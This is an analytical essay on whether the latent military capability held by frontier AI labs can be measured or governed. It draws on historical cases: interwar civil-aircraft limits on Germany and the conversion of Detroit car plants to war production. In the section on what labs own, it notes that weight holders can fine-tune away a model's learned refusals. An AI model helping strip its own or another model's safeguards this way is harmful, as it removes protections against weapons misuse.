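# Latent military capability in commercial frontier AI development: can it be measured or governed?

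## What latent military capability means and why it now sits in private AI labs

Latent military capability is military power that a country or company does not field but could produce from civilian assets it already has, such as factories, vehicles, stocks of material, laboratories or trained people. A shipyard that builds ferries but could build landing craft has some of it, as does a dye works that could make explosives. Governments have long tried to estimate what rivals could add to their visible forces and what they could draw on themselves. In the 2020s the question has come to apply to a handful of private companies, most of them American, that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

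Counting a country's fielded forces, the part of its military power that is ready today, can be badly misleading. Princeton political economist Klaus Knorr, who did much to define the subject, gives the example of Germany in his encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential*. In 1939 Germany produced only a fifth of the volume of combat munitions that it produced in 1944. A count of its weapons at the outbreak of war would have missed most of what it went on to produce.

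Economic power overstates latent military capability, because much of what an economy produces is of no use to an army and no government can quickly change that. Latent capability also differs from dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, because it belongs to a particular actor. A country that imports satellite receivers owns dual-use goods, but if it can neither make nor adapt them, it has gained little capacity to produce military power. The dual-use label also excludes very little, since almost every technology has some military use.

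An asset's value in a crisis depends heavily on its conversion time, the time from the decision to put it to military use until it does useful military work. Mobilisation is organised conversion on a national scale, in which a country turns its civilian industry, people and resources to military purposes.

### From war potential to latent power

Writers on strategy used the phrase "war potential" loosely until Knorr (1956) tried to develop a theory of it in *War Potential of Nations*. The book applies the term to every relevant element of military strength "other than the armed forces themselves". Earlier writers had listed many such elements, from raw materials and frontiers to national spirit and the quality of diplomacy. Knorr reduced them to economic capacity, the will to fight and administrative skill.

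Knorr's later encyclopedia article explains how the parts of war potential fit together. Economic capacity is the stock of people and resources suited to military work. Motivation determines what share of that stock a society is willing to give up, and administrative competence determines how much fighting power each unit committed yields. The parts combine more like multiplication than addition, because on Knorr's account a rich country whose people refuse all military effort has no war potential.

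Knorr also saw that much of the value of military potential depends on how quickly it can be converted to military use. A given economy is worth more militarily if its civilian products are already close to what the armed forces need and its workers and plant can switch easily. Knorr accepted that mobilising after an all-out nuclear war had begun would be pointless, because the war would be over before anyone could retool a factory. But he held that the wider ability to produce military power, in peace or war, still mattered, and he thought the most valuable resource among leading powers had become the capacity for scientific discovery and technical innovation.

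He acknowledged that he could not solve the measurement problem. Steel output, patriotism and competent officials have no common unit, so they cannot be added up. Among later scholars, Organski and Kugler kept the political element. In *The War Ledger*, they argued that predicting who wins a war requires measuring a government's capacity to mobilise resources as well as the resources themselves. John Mearsheimer, in his chapter *Wealth and Power*, instead narrowed the concept to what he could count. He defines "latent power" as the wealth and population from which a state can build forces, and he seeks to measure "mobilizable wealth", the part of that wealth actually available for defence.

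Britain and Russia in the nineteenth century show why the distinction matters. Their gross national products were similar for much of the century, but Russian peasants ate a large part of what they grew, and Russia lacked the industry to make modern arms in quantity. Mearsheimer therefore measures latent power between 1816 and 1960 by iron and steel production and energy consumption, weighted equally, and switches to national product only after 1960. His measure is usable but leaves out will and administration, which can lead to serious errors. Tellis and colleagues (2000), writing for the research organisation RAND, noted that some aggregate indices ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq failed in battle.

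### Why some civilian technology defeats arms control

Knorr and Mearsheimer asked how much a state could produce. A rival government must also tell from outside whether production has begun. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, built a theory of arms control on this problem. In their theory, a treaty that limits a weapon must let each side see enough to catch cheating, but any additional access may also teach an adversary something useful in a war. Two properties of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

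Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, where and how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Slow conversion gives observers more time to notice. Where distinguishability is low, permitted and forbidden work look the same in a satellite photograph, so the verifying side has to learn what goes on inside the building. Unless it has excellent spies, it has to send inspectors.

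Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into both the civilian economy and the armed forces. It determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and let each other inspect civilian drone factories. The inspectors can confirm that no armed drones are on the line, but they also see components used in other military drones and learn how many aircraft the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb or sabotage first. They may also learn trade secrets. Inspectors would learn much less of this from a niche technology, because it is built into few other things.

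When a technology is widely integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, any inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating also reveals too much sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

Their historical cases cover all four combinations:

- **Easy to distinguish, little integrated: long-range missiles after about 1970.** In 1964 Soviet space rockets and missiles still shared boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted inspections of both as part of a missile freeze, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two sides agreed limits.
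- **Easy to distinguish, widely integrated: warships.** Heavy guns and armour set a battleship apart from a freighter even in the shipyard. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could therefore rely on each side's own intelligence, and nobody had to open a dockyard to foreigners.
- **Hard to distinguish, little integrated: nuclear technology.** The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors must go in, but what they see tells them little about tanks or aircraft. Most states have accepted them.
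- **Hard to distinguish, widely integrated: satellites from the 1970s on.** A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by then armies and businesses both depended on space systems. Negotiations to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A Reagan administration report of 1984 gave both halves of the reason: nobody could verify a comprehensive ban without close inspection, and close inspection would disclose too much.

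The pattern holds fairly well across the 24 weapons technologies and 29 historical cases that Vaynman and Volpe examined. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no adequate means of verification. But five is a small number, and Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. They also left out the balance of power and domestic politics, either of which can prevent a treaty even when the weapon is easy to observe.

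Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI will fall in the dead zone, because signs of military use would be buried in software and the technology is spreading throughout civilian and military life. But their data set deliberately excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and a general-purpose AI model is mostly that kind of technology. They say that the excluded technologies would mostly score as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no treaty limits them, but they add that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their forecast for AI is therefore a reasonable extension of the theory to a kind of technology on which they did not test it. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, extends the argument by asking how distinguishable AI models are at each stage of their development. For dead-zone technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them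 rather than what they possess, but violations would then come to light only after the damage was done.

### Five questions about any civilian asset

These theories raise the same five questions about an airliner of 1932, a car plant of 1941 or a language model of 2026: what its holder could convert to military use, what steps that would take, how fast it could happen, how visible it would be to outsiders, and who would decide to do it.

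The "what" needs to be specific because a car company's buildings, machine tools, engineers and purchasing department may not be equally useful for making bombers. The steps matter because each one can fail or be held up by a shortage, and because any new construction may be visible in photographs. The observation window that Vaynman and Volpe describe connects speed with visibility. A rival has time to respond to a conversion that takes two years, but one that takes a week may be finished before an intelligence service reports it.

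Knorr addressed the question of decision through his concept of military motivation, which he treated as something a nation aggregates through its political process, with the government organising the result. When a private company holds the asset, both the company and the state make decisions. The company's managers may offer the asset, sell it on conditions or refuse, and the state may pay, persuade or compel them. Assuming that the company will cooperate therefore leaves out part of what an estimate of national capability needs to establish.

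### What a frontier lab owns

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Such a company could contribute four things to a military effort: model weights, computing power, staff and methods.

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, also called parameters, the enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers process vast quantities of text, code and other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Training takes a great deal of computing and expert labour, but the result is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. Frontier labs mostly keep the weights of their best models on guarded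 servers and sell access over the internet, so customers send questions and receive answers without getting a copy of the model.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs its own computing power. The amount available affects what the model can do as well as how many customers a lab can serve. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) note in *AI and International Security* that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning effort become possible when it has enough computing power to work through the problem. The same weights are therefore more useful to an owner with more machines, and a test that uses little computing power can understate what a model can do. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation.

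Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a general model its own record-keeping, and an army could do the same with intelligence reports. Labs also use further training to make models refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Because refusals are learned, more fine-tuning can weaken or remove them. Anyone who holds the model's weights can do this without the lab's permission, while a customer who only rents access is limited to what the lab permits.

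Staff and methods are harder to list. They include the people who know why a training run failed and how to recover it, and unpublished techniques for preparing data and for training and testing models. A government that obtained a lab's weights, whether by theft or surrender, would have the current model but would still need those people and methods, or its own equivalents, to make the next one.

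Adapting a general-purpose language model for military use can take few steps. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes an early demonstration by Palantir, an American data-analysis company with large defence contracts. Palantir used a version of a twenty-billion-parameter open language model from EleutherAI, a research group, tuned for the purpose, and connected it to live battlefield data. The resulting assistant described the situation and proposed courses of action. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed the original model for use in conflict. The conversion required no factory retooling and involved nothing that satellite images would have shown.

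The eight-minute promotional video is weak evidence of military value because it does not show whether the advice was good or whether a headquarters under fire would have used it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compares an unprepared military to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. This ability to assimilate AI is a form of what Knorr called administrative competence. Software may shorten the technical steps of conversion to days without speeding up the organisational ones.

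### Private money and defence research budgets

Governments paid for much of the decisive military technology of the Cold War and so had first claim on it. In frontier AI, by contrast, Trusilo and Danks observe that many of the leading models come from well-funded companies, with universities and government agencies playing a smaller part. The cost of developing these models is a large part of the reason.

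Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development, testing and evaluation at about $140 billion, and cite an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Their employer sells AI and stands to gain if governments come to regard it as a source of national power, but the underlying numbers are easy enough to check, and the spending has since grown.

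Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to the October tally in *Follow the CAPEX* by the commentator Charles Fitzgerald (2026). EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. The combined spending is a little over five times the Pentagon figure for the year before.

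| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Department of Defense | about $140 billion (2025) | research, development, testing and evaluation |
| Amazon | $220 billion (2026 guidance) | capital spending |
| Google | $195–205 billion (2026 guidance) | capital spending |
| Microsoft | $170 billion (2026 guidance) | capital spending |
| Meta | $135–145 billion (2026 guidance) | capital spending |

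Three of the four companies each plan to spend more than the department's whole research budget, and Meta plans to spend about as much. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says the four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on chips and data-centre construction, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts the quarter's total at over $210 billion.

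The two columns measure different kinds of spending. A defence research budget pays for scientists, prototypes and trials across every sort of weapon, while the Pentagon buys its finished equipment from a separate account. Capital spending buys buildings and machines, many of which will serve ordinary cloud customers or rank advertisements, and it excludes most salaries. Pruet and colleagues concede that public accounts do not normally separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running commercial services. The five-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of who does more military research, or even more AI research. It is better evidence that companies are building the computing infrastructure for frontier AI on private land and with private money, on a scale the Pentagon could not match from its present research budget.

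A determined state could still outspend the companies. The United States spent roughly $306 billion fighting the Axis powers between 1941 and 1945, which by Mearsheimer's figures was about three times its 1940 national product. But building data centres and assembling research teams takes time, so a government in a hurry would turn first to existing ones. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring that delay for computing, from the policy decision until the capacity is online.

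The existing capability is also divided among several companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on other companies' computing. One firm may therefore hold the weights while another holds the machines that run them, and a government that wanted both might have to deal with each firm. These companies do not build with mobilisation in mind, and their spending depends on investors. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, after a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and that investors marked their shares down. If lenders and shareholders become less willing to fund this spending, the country's latent capability will grow more slowly, regardless of what defence planners had expected.

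## Civil aircraft as potential bombers, 1919 to 1934

Between the world wars, governments worried that a country could quickly turn its civil aviation into an air force. Private companies built and flew aircraft that carried passengers between capitals, and many officials believed these aircraft could carry bombs over the same routes. The victors of the First World War limited Germany's civil aircraft, but then failed for more than a decade to agree on limits for their own.

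### Banning an industry, 1919 to 1922

The Treaty of Versailles left Germany without a military or naval air force. Its terms, printed in the US State Department's *Air clauses*, required Germany to surrender its military aircraft, engines and airship sheds. They also banned building or importing any aircraft in Germany, including civil ones, for six months after the treaty took effect in January 1920. But the articles contained no test for distinguishing civil from military aircraft once building resumed.

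The Allies extended the ban well beyond six months. Vocke (1981) reports in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, a history of German civil aircraft registration, that in May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. To avoid occupation, Germany had to accept the longer ban and whatever definition of a military aircraft the Allies later wrote. The German government gave in, and the ban lasted until 5 May 1922.

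Evasion was widespread. Firms cut the Allied approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitted them to better machines of the same type. When inspectors called, firms left the approved aircraft on the airfield and hid newer ones in neighbouring buildings. In February 1922 the Allied control commission listed 190 aircraft that German firms had built, or were still building, in breach of the ban. About a hundred of them were Junkers F 13s, a small all-metal airliner. The two sides agreed that a quarter of the aircraft would be surrendered and the rest released when the ban ended. But many of the F 13s had already gone abroad, some as far as Colombia, so the inspectors could not collect their share even though they had a fair idea of what German firms were building.

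### The Nine Rules

In April 1922 the Allies finally gave Germany their definition, known as the Nine Rules. Seven set technical limits and two dealt with registration. The French under-secretary for air, Laurent Eynac, explained the rules to the press, and New Zealand's Evening Post summarised his account in *German Air Traffic* (1922).

| Feature | An aircraft counted as military if |
| --- | --- |
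| Ceiling | it could climb to 4,000 metres |
| Speed | it could exceed 170 km/h at a height of 2,000 metres |
| Useful load | it could carry more than 600 kg, including crew and instruments |
| Fuel | it could carry more than a set maximum |
| Controls | it could fly without a pilot |
| Fittings | it lent itself to military installations |
| Airship volume | it exceeded 30,000 cubic metres (rigid), 25,000 (semi-rigid) or 20,000 (non-rigid) |

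An aircraft over any of these limits counted as military, whatever its owner used it for. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reported in March that Germany would have to destroy any such aircraft. The limits were tight enough that two crew and five passengers, at 80 kilograms each, would have used up nearly all of the permitted load.

The Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, a small Allied body under a British air force officer, enforced the rules. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new aircraft before building began, and the committee checked the design against the limits. Its inspectors then visited the factories. Firms had to declare every plant that made aviation material, and the authorities kept a register of all aircraft, pilots and student pilots. Stocks of engines and spare parts could be no larger than the civil fleet needed, because surplus engines would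 have been a reserve for an air force.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that states will resist inspection this intrusive. Vocke notes that the factory visits gave the Allies a good view of German technical development, and is surprised at how little they used it. Germany had to accept the exposure because it had lost the war. The committee's paperwork was also a poor guide to production. Makers submitted designs they had no firm plan to build, to keep their options open, so the published lists of approved types included many aircraft that were never built.

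### What the rules did to German aviation

The clearest casualty was the Staaken E 4/20, an all-metal, four-engined airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. Its makers finished it in September 1920, well before the Allies had settled their definition. It could fly at over 200 km/h, nearly as fast as the best fighters of 1920. Its owners had to scrap it in November 1922. The Allies also applied the rules to aircraft they had released for civil use, including wartime machines already obsolete for combat. Meanwhile, one Fokker D VII, a single-seat fighter, spent years in Hamburg taking weather readings for the German marine observatory. It needed no registration because its climbs officially counted as flights within the aerodrome zone.

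German manufacturers complained that the limits made flying more dangerous. Felix Kasinger, director of their association, made this case to a British journalist in *German Aircraft*, a July 1922 article that the Evening Post reprinted from the Daily Telegraph. Aircraft need spare engine power for bad weather, and the International Air Traffic Association held that cross-country flying should use no more than two-thirds of an aircraft's engine power. Capping performance reduced that reserve. Kasinger also said that no sharp distinction yet existed between military and civil aircraft. He was an interested party, but his opponents agreed with him on this point while reaching the opposite conclusion about the limits.

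The German aircraft industry was private, but the state was partly responsible for the decision to preserve its military potential. The transport ministry gave firms financial incentives to open plants abroad so that they would keep their expertise. Junkers moved production to the Soviet Union and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark, and Heinkel to Sweden. The head of the ministry's aviation department was a former army major who had the confidence of the Reichswehr, the German army, which supported civil aviation in many ways until 1932.

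Eynac admitted that German construction in Holland, Switzerland and Spain, outside all control, was a delicate point. His very rough estimate of the danger was that Germany, which he believed could use its existing means of production, could soon build a fleet of 5,000 to 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. Even the lower figure was more than forty times the 108 aircraft that the German transport ministry had listed in September 1921 as cleared for air traffic.

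### Why the Allies lifted the limits in 1926

In March 1924 Germany asked for changes to the limits, arguing that aviation had advanced since 1922, and the Allied experts agreed. Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, shows in *German aviation restrictions* that the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told members in 1925 that the speed limit had risen from 170 to 180 km/h and the load limit from 600 to 900 kilograms. The new speed limit was still below the speed the Staaken airliner had reached five years earlier.

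The rules also hindered other countries' airlines. Germany lay across the main European air routes and could refuse foreign airlines passage. In the same exchange Captain Benn, a member of Parliament, called this one of the greatest difficulties facing European commercial aviation, and Chamberlain did not dispute it.

A political agreement settled the dispute over technical limits. The Locarno treaties of 1925 had improved relations between Germany and its former enemies, and the US State Department treats the aviation agreement of May 1926 as part of that settlement. The Allies withdrew their committee and dropped the limits. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force and agreed to keep full lists of its factories, engines and pilots at the disposal of the League of Nations. Over six years, no more than 36 members of its army and navy could hold pilot's licences. By April 1926 the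 negotiators were arguing about pilots rather than technical limits. *An Air-Service Question*, a Reuters telegram from that month, reports that one of the last disputes was over Germany's demand that its airlines be free to hire former air force officers.

### Washington: no limits among equals

The victors had considered limits on their own aircraft at the Washington Conference of 1921 to 1922, which produced the naval treaty. A committee of aircraft experts from the five main naval powers reported at the end of December 1921. According to *Air Forces*, a press telegram from Washington, the experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes any country should have, because they thought it impossible to limit the number of peacetime aeroplanes that could be turned to war. Capping only military aircraft would have favoured whichever country had the largest civil fleet, and capping civil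 aircraft would have held back a young transport industry that governments wanted to expand.

The same conference did agree on a rule for merchant ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), Salmond's report as New Zealand's delegate, records that the naval treaty forbade governments to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening the decks for guns of up to six inches. Negotiators could write that rule because arming a merchant ship takes structural work, which makes the change relatively easy to distinguish. Salmond regretted that they had found no similar rule for aircraft, and pointed out that the treaty restricted battleships but left aircraft, their most formidable enemy, free to develop.

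About ten weeks after the experts reported, France and Britain agreed on the technical limits for Germany, though they still had not solved the measurement problem. They could impose crude limits and inspections on a defeated country, but neither would have accepted the same treatment.

### Geneva: putting airliners under international ownership

The question came back when the League began preparing a general disarmament conference. In 1927 its Preparatory Commission looked favourably on a proposal to limit both the number of military aircraft and their horsepower, according to the press cable *Question of Limitation*. A limit on numbers alone would encourage countries to build bigger bombers, and one on horsepower alone would encourage more small ones.

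When the conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed removing large aircraft from national control. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (Zaidi, 2021) describes the fullest form of the period's proposals, in which states would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own air force and airline. Zaidi explains that the idea appealed because aircraft had apparently policed large imperial territories cheaply, and internationalists thought they were the only weapon that could enable the League to enforce its decisions.

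The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (April 1932) set out the civilian half of the scheme. Only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions could lawfully own transport aircraft above a certain empty weight. The unions would decide on routes and divide orders for new aircraft among the member states' factories, and international companies with crews of mixed nationality would fly the aircraft. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time, and member states would promise never to seize it.

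The memorandum left the weight limit blank and acknowledged in a footnote that such a limit might not be enough to prevent military use and that the conference might also need to cap engine power. The scheme was also weak because airfields would remain national property. When war broke out, many of the League's airliners would be on a belligerent's territory, with little more than that state's promise to protect them.

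In July 1932 the conference resolved to ban air attacks on civilians outright. It would also abolish all bombing from the air, but only if members agreed how to make the ban effective. That meant regulating civil aircraft and placing those above set limits under an international regime. By October delegates had still not agreed on which air weapons were offensive, according to *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, which the Spanish delegate de Madariaga (1932) presented to the conference's steering body. A sub-committee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, personnel, subsidies and publicity, but not yet the parts on supervision and the international regime, on which the rest depended.

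Support for the plan came with reservations that largely undid it:

- **France** proposed it, but as part of a wider demand for security guarantees. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French Foreign Ministry's archives for the contemporary charge that the plan's designers did not intend to disarm at all.
- **Britain** was divided. *World police for world peace* (2009) recounts the November 1932 speech in which Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, warned that "The bomber will always get through". He spoke favourably, if without much hope, of abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation internationally. In February 1933 Anthony Eden, a junior foreign minister, argued at Geneva that there could be no end to air forces without such control. But Hansard (1933) shows one member of Parliament pressing that same month for a prolonged inquiry before anything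 happened. In May, according to the press telegram *War from Air*, Britain caused a storm by asking to keep bombers for police work in remote regions.
- **The United States** would not take part in the civilian scheme. Its delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that international control was neither feasible nor desirable for a country with its geography, as *Control of Aviation* reported in February 1933. That spring the new secretary of state, Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the American Delegate*, wrote that the president ultimately wanted to forbid any use of aircraft in war. But he regarded the plan then on the table as only a step.

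Germany withdrew from the conference in October 1933 and announced in March 1935 that it had an air force. Three months later the plan was still before the air committee, and Eden told Parliament that pressing for new talks would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935). Filling the blank in the French memorandum would probably not have saved the scheme, although the blank was a real difficulty. The governments that mattered most each wanted an exemption or a guarantee that the others would not give, and nobody could force them as the Allies had forced Germany.

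### The Junkers Ju 52

The French memorandum was based on the claim that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The Junkers Ju 52 is the usual example. The three-engined version first flew in 1932 and became Lufthansa's standard airliner. By 1934 Junkers was delivering a bomber version to Germany's still secret air force, and from 1936 German crews used Ju 52s as bombers in the Spanish Civil War.

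This supports a weaker claim than the French one. The bomber was a separate version that the factory built with bomb magazines in the fuselage and positions for gunners. It was also a slow, poorly protected stopgap. The engine in its nose left no room there for a bomb-aimer, and the air force moved it to transport work as purpose-built bombers arrived. The conversion began with military planning rather than with an airline. The German aviation historians' association ADL cites an army order of May 1930 that set out a programme of air rearmament for 1931 to 1937 and anticipated larger orders for the aircraft industry. The most useful thing Germany converted was an industry that could build large metal aircraft in series, and that took a state with a plan and money.

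The 1925 version of the Nine Rules would have banned the Ju 52, which seated up to 17 passengers and flew far faster than 180 km/h, along with almost any other competitive airliner of 1932. Airlines want speed, ceiling and load capacity as much as air forces do, so a limit on these qualities has to rise as civil aircraft improve or it will hold them back. Computing thresholds in AI law raise the same difficulty. Lists of factories and quotas on military pilots replaced the limits in 1926. These were more closely tied to what an air force needs, but they worked only where someone could check them, and from the mid-1920s the German army trained its pilots in secret at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union.

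## American car makers and the conversion to war production, 1940 to 1944

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for a force of 50,000 military aircraft. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, that was roughly as many aircraft as the United States had built since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. American aircraft makers still worked in small batches, with skilled mechanics adjusting the parts as they assembled each aircraft. The car industry mass-produced complicated machines and had spare capacity, so unions, manufacturers and officials were soon arguing over how much of the industry could build aircraft.

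### Surge, conversion and new plant

To get more arms from its industry, the United States asked for a surge in production, converted civilian factories and built new ones, all at the same time.

In a surge, an arms maker increases output from its existing plant, usually by adding shifts and machines. Time magazine reported that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney had raised its capacity nearly tenfold between January 1939 and August 1940. By then it was also extending its factory to double that capacity, to between 17,000 and 20,000 engines a year by late 1941. A surge is quick because the firm already knows how to make the product, but a small firm soon runs out of floor space and has to expand its factory.

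In a conversion, a civilian factory switches from its usual product to a military one. American car makers stopped building civilian vehicles within weeks of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Within months, government work made up 90 percent of business at companies such as General Motors, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Knorr's point about closeness to military needs applies here, because a truck factory needs few changes to make army trucks. Army trucks were among the industry's most useful products. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* says that the United States sent hundreds of thousands of trucks to the Soviet Union, which made Soviet ground forces much more mobile.

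Building a new plant takes longest, but the owner can design it around the weapon. After seeing Pratt & Whitney's factory, Ford's production manager, Charles Sorensen, broke ground for an $11 million aircraft-engine plant before he had a contract for the engines.

### The Reuther plan

On 23 December 1940 Philip Murray, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, announced a plan to build fighters with the car industry's idle capacity. Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers was the plan's main author. Murray said the industry could build 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year, after six months' preparation (Auckland Star, 1940). He put the idle capacity at about 4 million cars a year, more than Britain, Germany, France, Italy, the Soviet Union and Japan produced together. Roosevelt told reporters that his government was studying the idea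 seriously.

The covering letter in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* proposed making aircraft using existing plant with new tools and dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into parts. Reuther did not claim that a car line could make aircraft without changes. The machine tools that cut and grind metal, such as lathes and grinders, were harder to replace, and most of the dispute was about them.

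The union based its estimate on car output. In a radio talk that December, Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, said that the industry worked at 50 percent of its maximum capacity over the year and that the other half could be adapted to aircraft. He added that its tool and die makers, the craftsmen who would have to prepare the new equipment, were partly idle. But car output does not show how many machine tools were suitable for aircraft work. A lathe may stand idle for half the year and still be unable to cut an aircraft part accurately enough. The yearly average also includes busy months, when the car makers would have needed the same machines themselves.

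Government production experts reluctantly called the plan impractical, according to an Associated Press report in the Auckland Star, *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941). They could not find enough machine tools, new or old, or enough aluminium, and they had already assigned car plants to other defence work. On this view, only a small share of tools was available for aircraft, however much floor space was idle.

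Judging by what they did, the car makers gave up labour and metal more readily than equipment. Ford chose to put up new buildings for engines and bombers. In 1941 the car makers agreed to cut their output of 1942 models, which by Time's account released an estimated 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel for defence. Two days later they made available another $35 million worth of machine tooling, less than the reported cost of Ford's bomber plant alone. An article preserved in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* called the figure of 500 planes a day "ridiculous on the face of it", on the grounds that Detroit in late 1940 lacked certain key machine tools and skills that aircraft production required.

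Later production supports the sceptics on numbers and speed. American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, their best year. That is about 320 a day over 300 working days, the number Murray's figures imply, and it came after four years of expansion rather than six months. The comparison is a little unfair to Reuther, because the 1944 total included large bombers, which took far more work than fighters. Reuther was right, though, that the car industry could do much more for defence than its owners offered in 1940. Whole companies turned to military work once civilian production stopped. Nobody tried his plan in 1941, so it is uncertain how many aircraft an earlier conversion would have added.

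### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, shows how long the work took a willing company with ample money. Sorensen had seen Consolidated Aircraft building the B-24, a four-engined heavy bomber it had designed, and boasted that Ford could build one every hour. The government initially rejected the proposal, Business Insider reports, but on 3 March 1941 it gave Ford a $480 million contract for 800 complete aircraft and 1,200 sets of airframe parts for other factories to assemble.

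| Date | Time since contract | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March 1941 | – | Ford wins the contract |
| 1 October 1942 | 19 months | first bomber leaves the line |
| End of 1942 | 22 months | 56 bombers in total |
| January 1943 | 23 months | 37 bombers in the month |
| March 1944 | 36 months | one bomber every 63 minutes |
| September 1944 | 42 months | 6,000th bomber |
| May 1945 | 50 months | production ends after 8,685 bombers |

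The dates and totals for 1942 come from Assembly Magazine, and the January figure comes from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. The figures for 1944 and 1945 come from *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, published by The Henry Ford, a museum that holds many of Ford Motor Company's records. Another of the museum's pages dates the 63-minute rate to April 1944.

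Peak monthly output is also a little uncertain. B24 Australia's *The Manufacturing of the B-24 Bomber* gives 650 aircraft in the best month. Assembly Magazine describes a working day of two nine-hour shifts, and at one aircraft every 63 minutes, that comes to about 17 a day, or some 510 in a month without a day off. The higher figure may include the sets of parts that Ford sent by road and rail to Tulsa and Fort Worth, or the plant may have worked longer hours.

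Willow Run's conversion time therefore depends on what counts as useful military work. It was nearly 19 months if one finished bomber is enough, and three years if the plant had to reach the rate Sorensen had promised. For most of the time in between, the plant, which newspapers nicknamed "Will it Run?", gave the air force little that the bomber's designer could not have supplied from its own factories.

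Tooling probably took most of the time before the first aircraft was finished. The plant was ready for training workers after six months and $47 million, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II*, an enthusiasts' page. If construction began soon after the contract, about a year then passed before the first bomber. Ford had to redraw the aircraft and make special tools for it. According to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*, Ford's engineers divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 smaller ones, so that teams could work on them separately before joining them on the line. The manufacturing consultancy Strategos counts 25,000 initial drawings and more than 488,000 parts.

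A labour shortage delayed full output at Ford's Willow Run plant. There were too few homes nearby, and the armed forces were drafting young men. The government put up dormitories and small houses for 3,000 people within days, then added a thousand trailers, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. The settlement eventually housed more than 15,000 people. Women eventually made up about a third of the assembly-line workers. By the end of 1943 the plant employed more than 42,000 people.

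Design changes by the military also slowed production in this period. Ford's method needed a fixed design because each change meant altering expensive equipment along the line, whereas a conventional aircraft maker could more easily give its mechanics new instructions. Ford's specialised tools made high output possible in 1944 but made the plant slower to adapt in 1942 and 1943. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts that Edsel Ford, the company's president, blamed the design changes when Harry Truman visited the plant as head of a committee on wartime waste. Truman regarded this as an excuse. Ford had an obvious interest in blaming its customer, but the explanation is plausible, since Strategos counts thousands of changes over the plant's life. Labour problems and design changes overlapped, so the figures do not separate their effects in the 17 months after the first aircraft.

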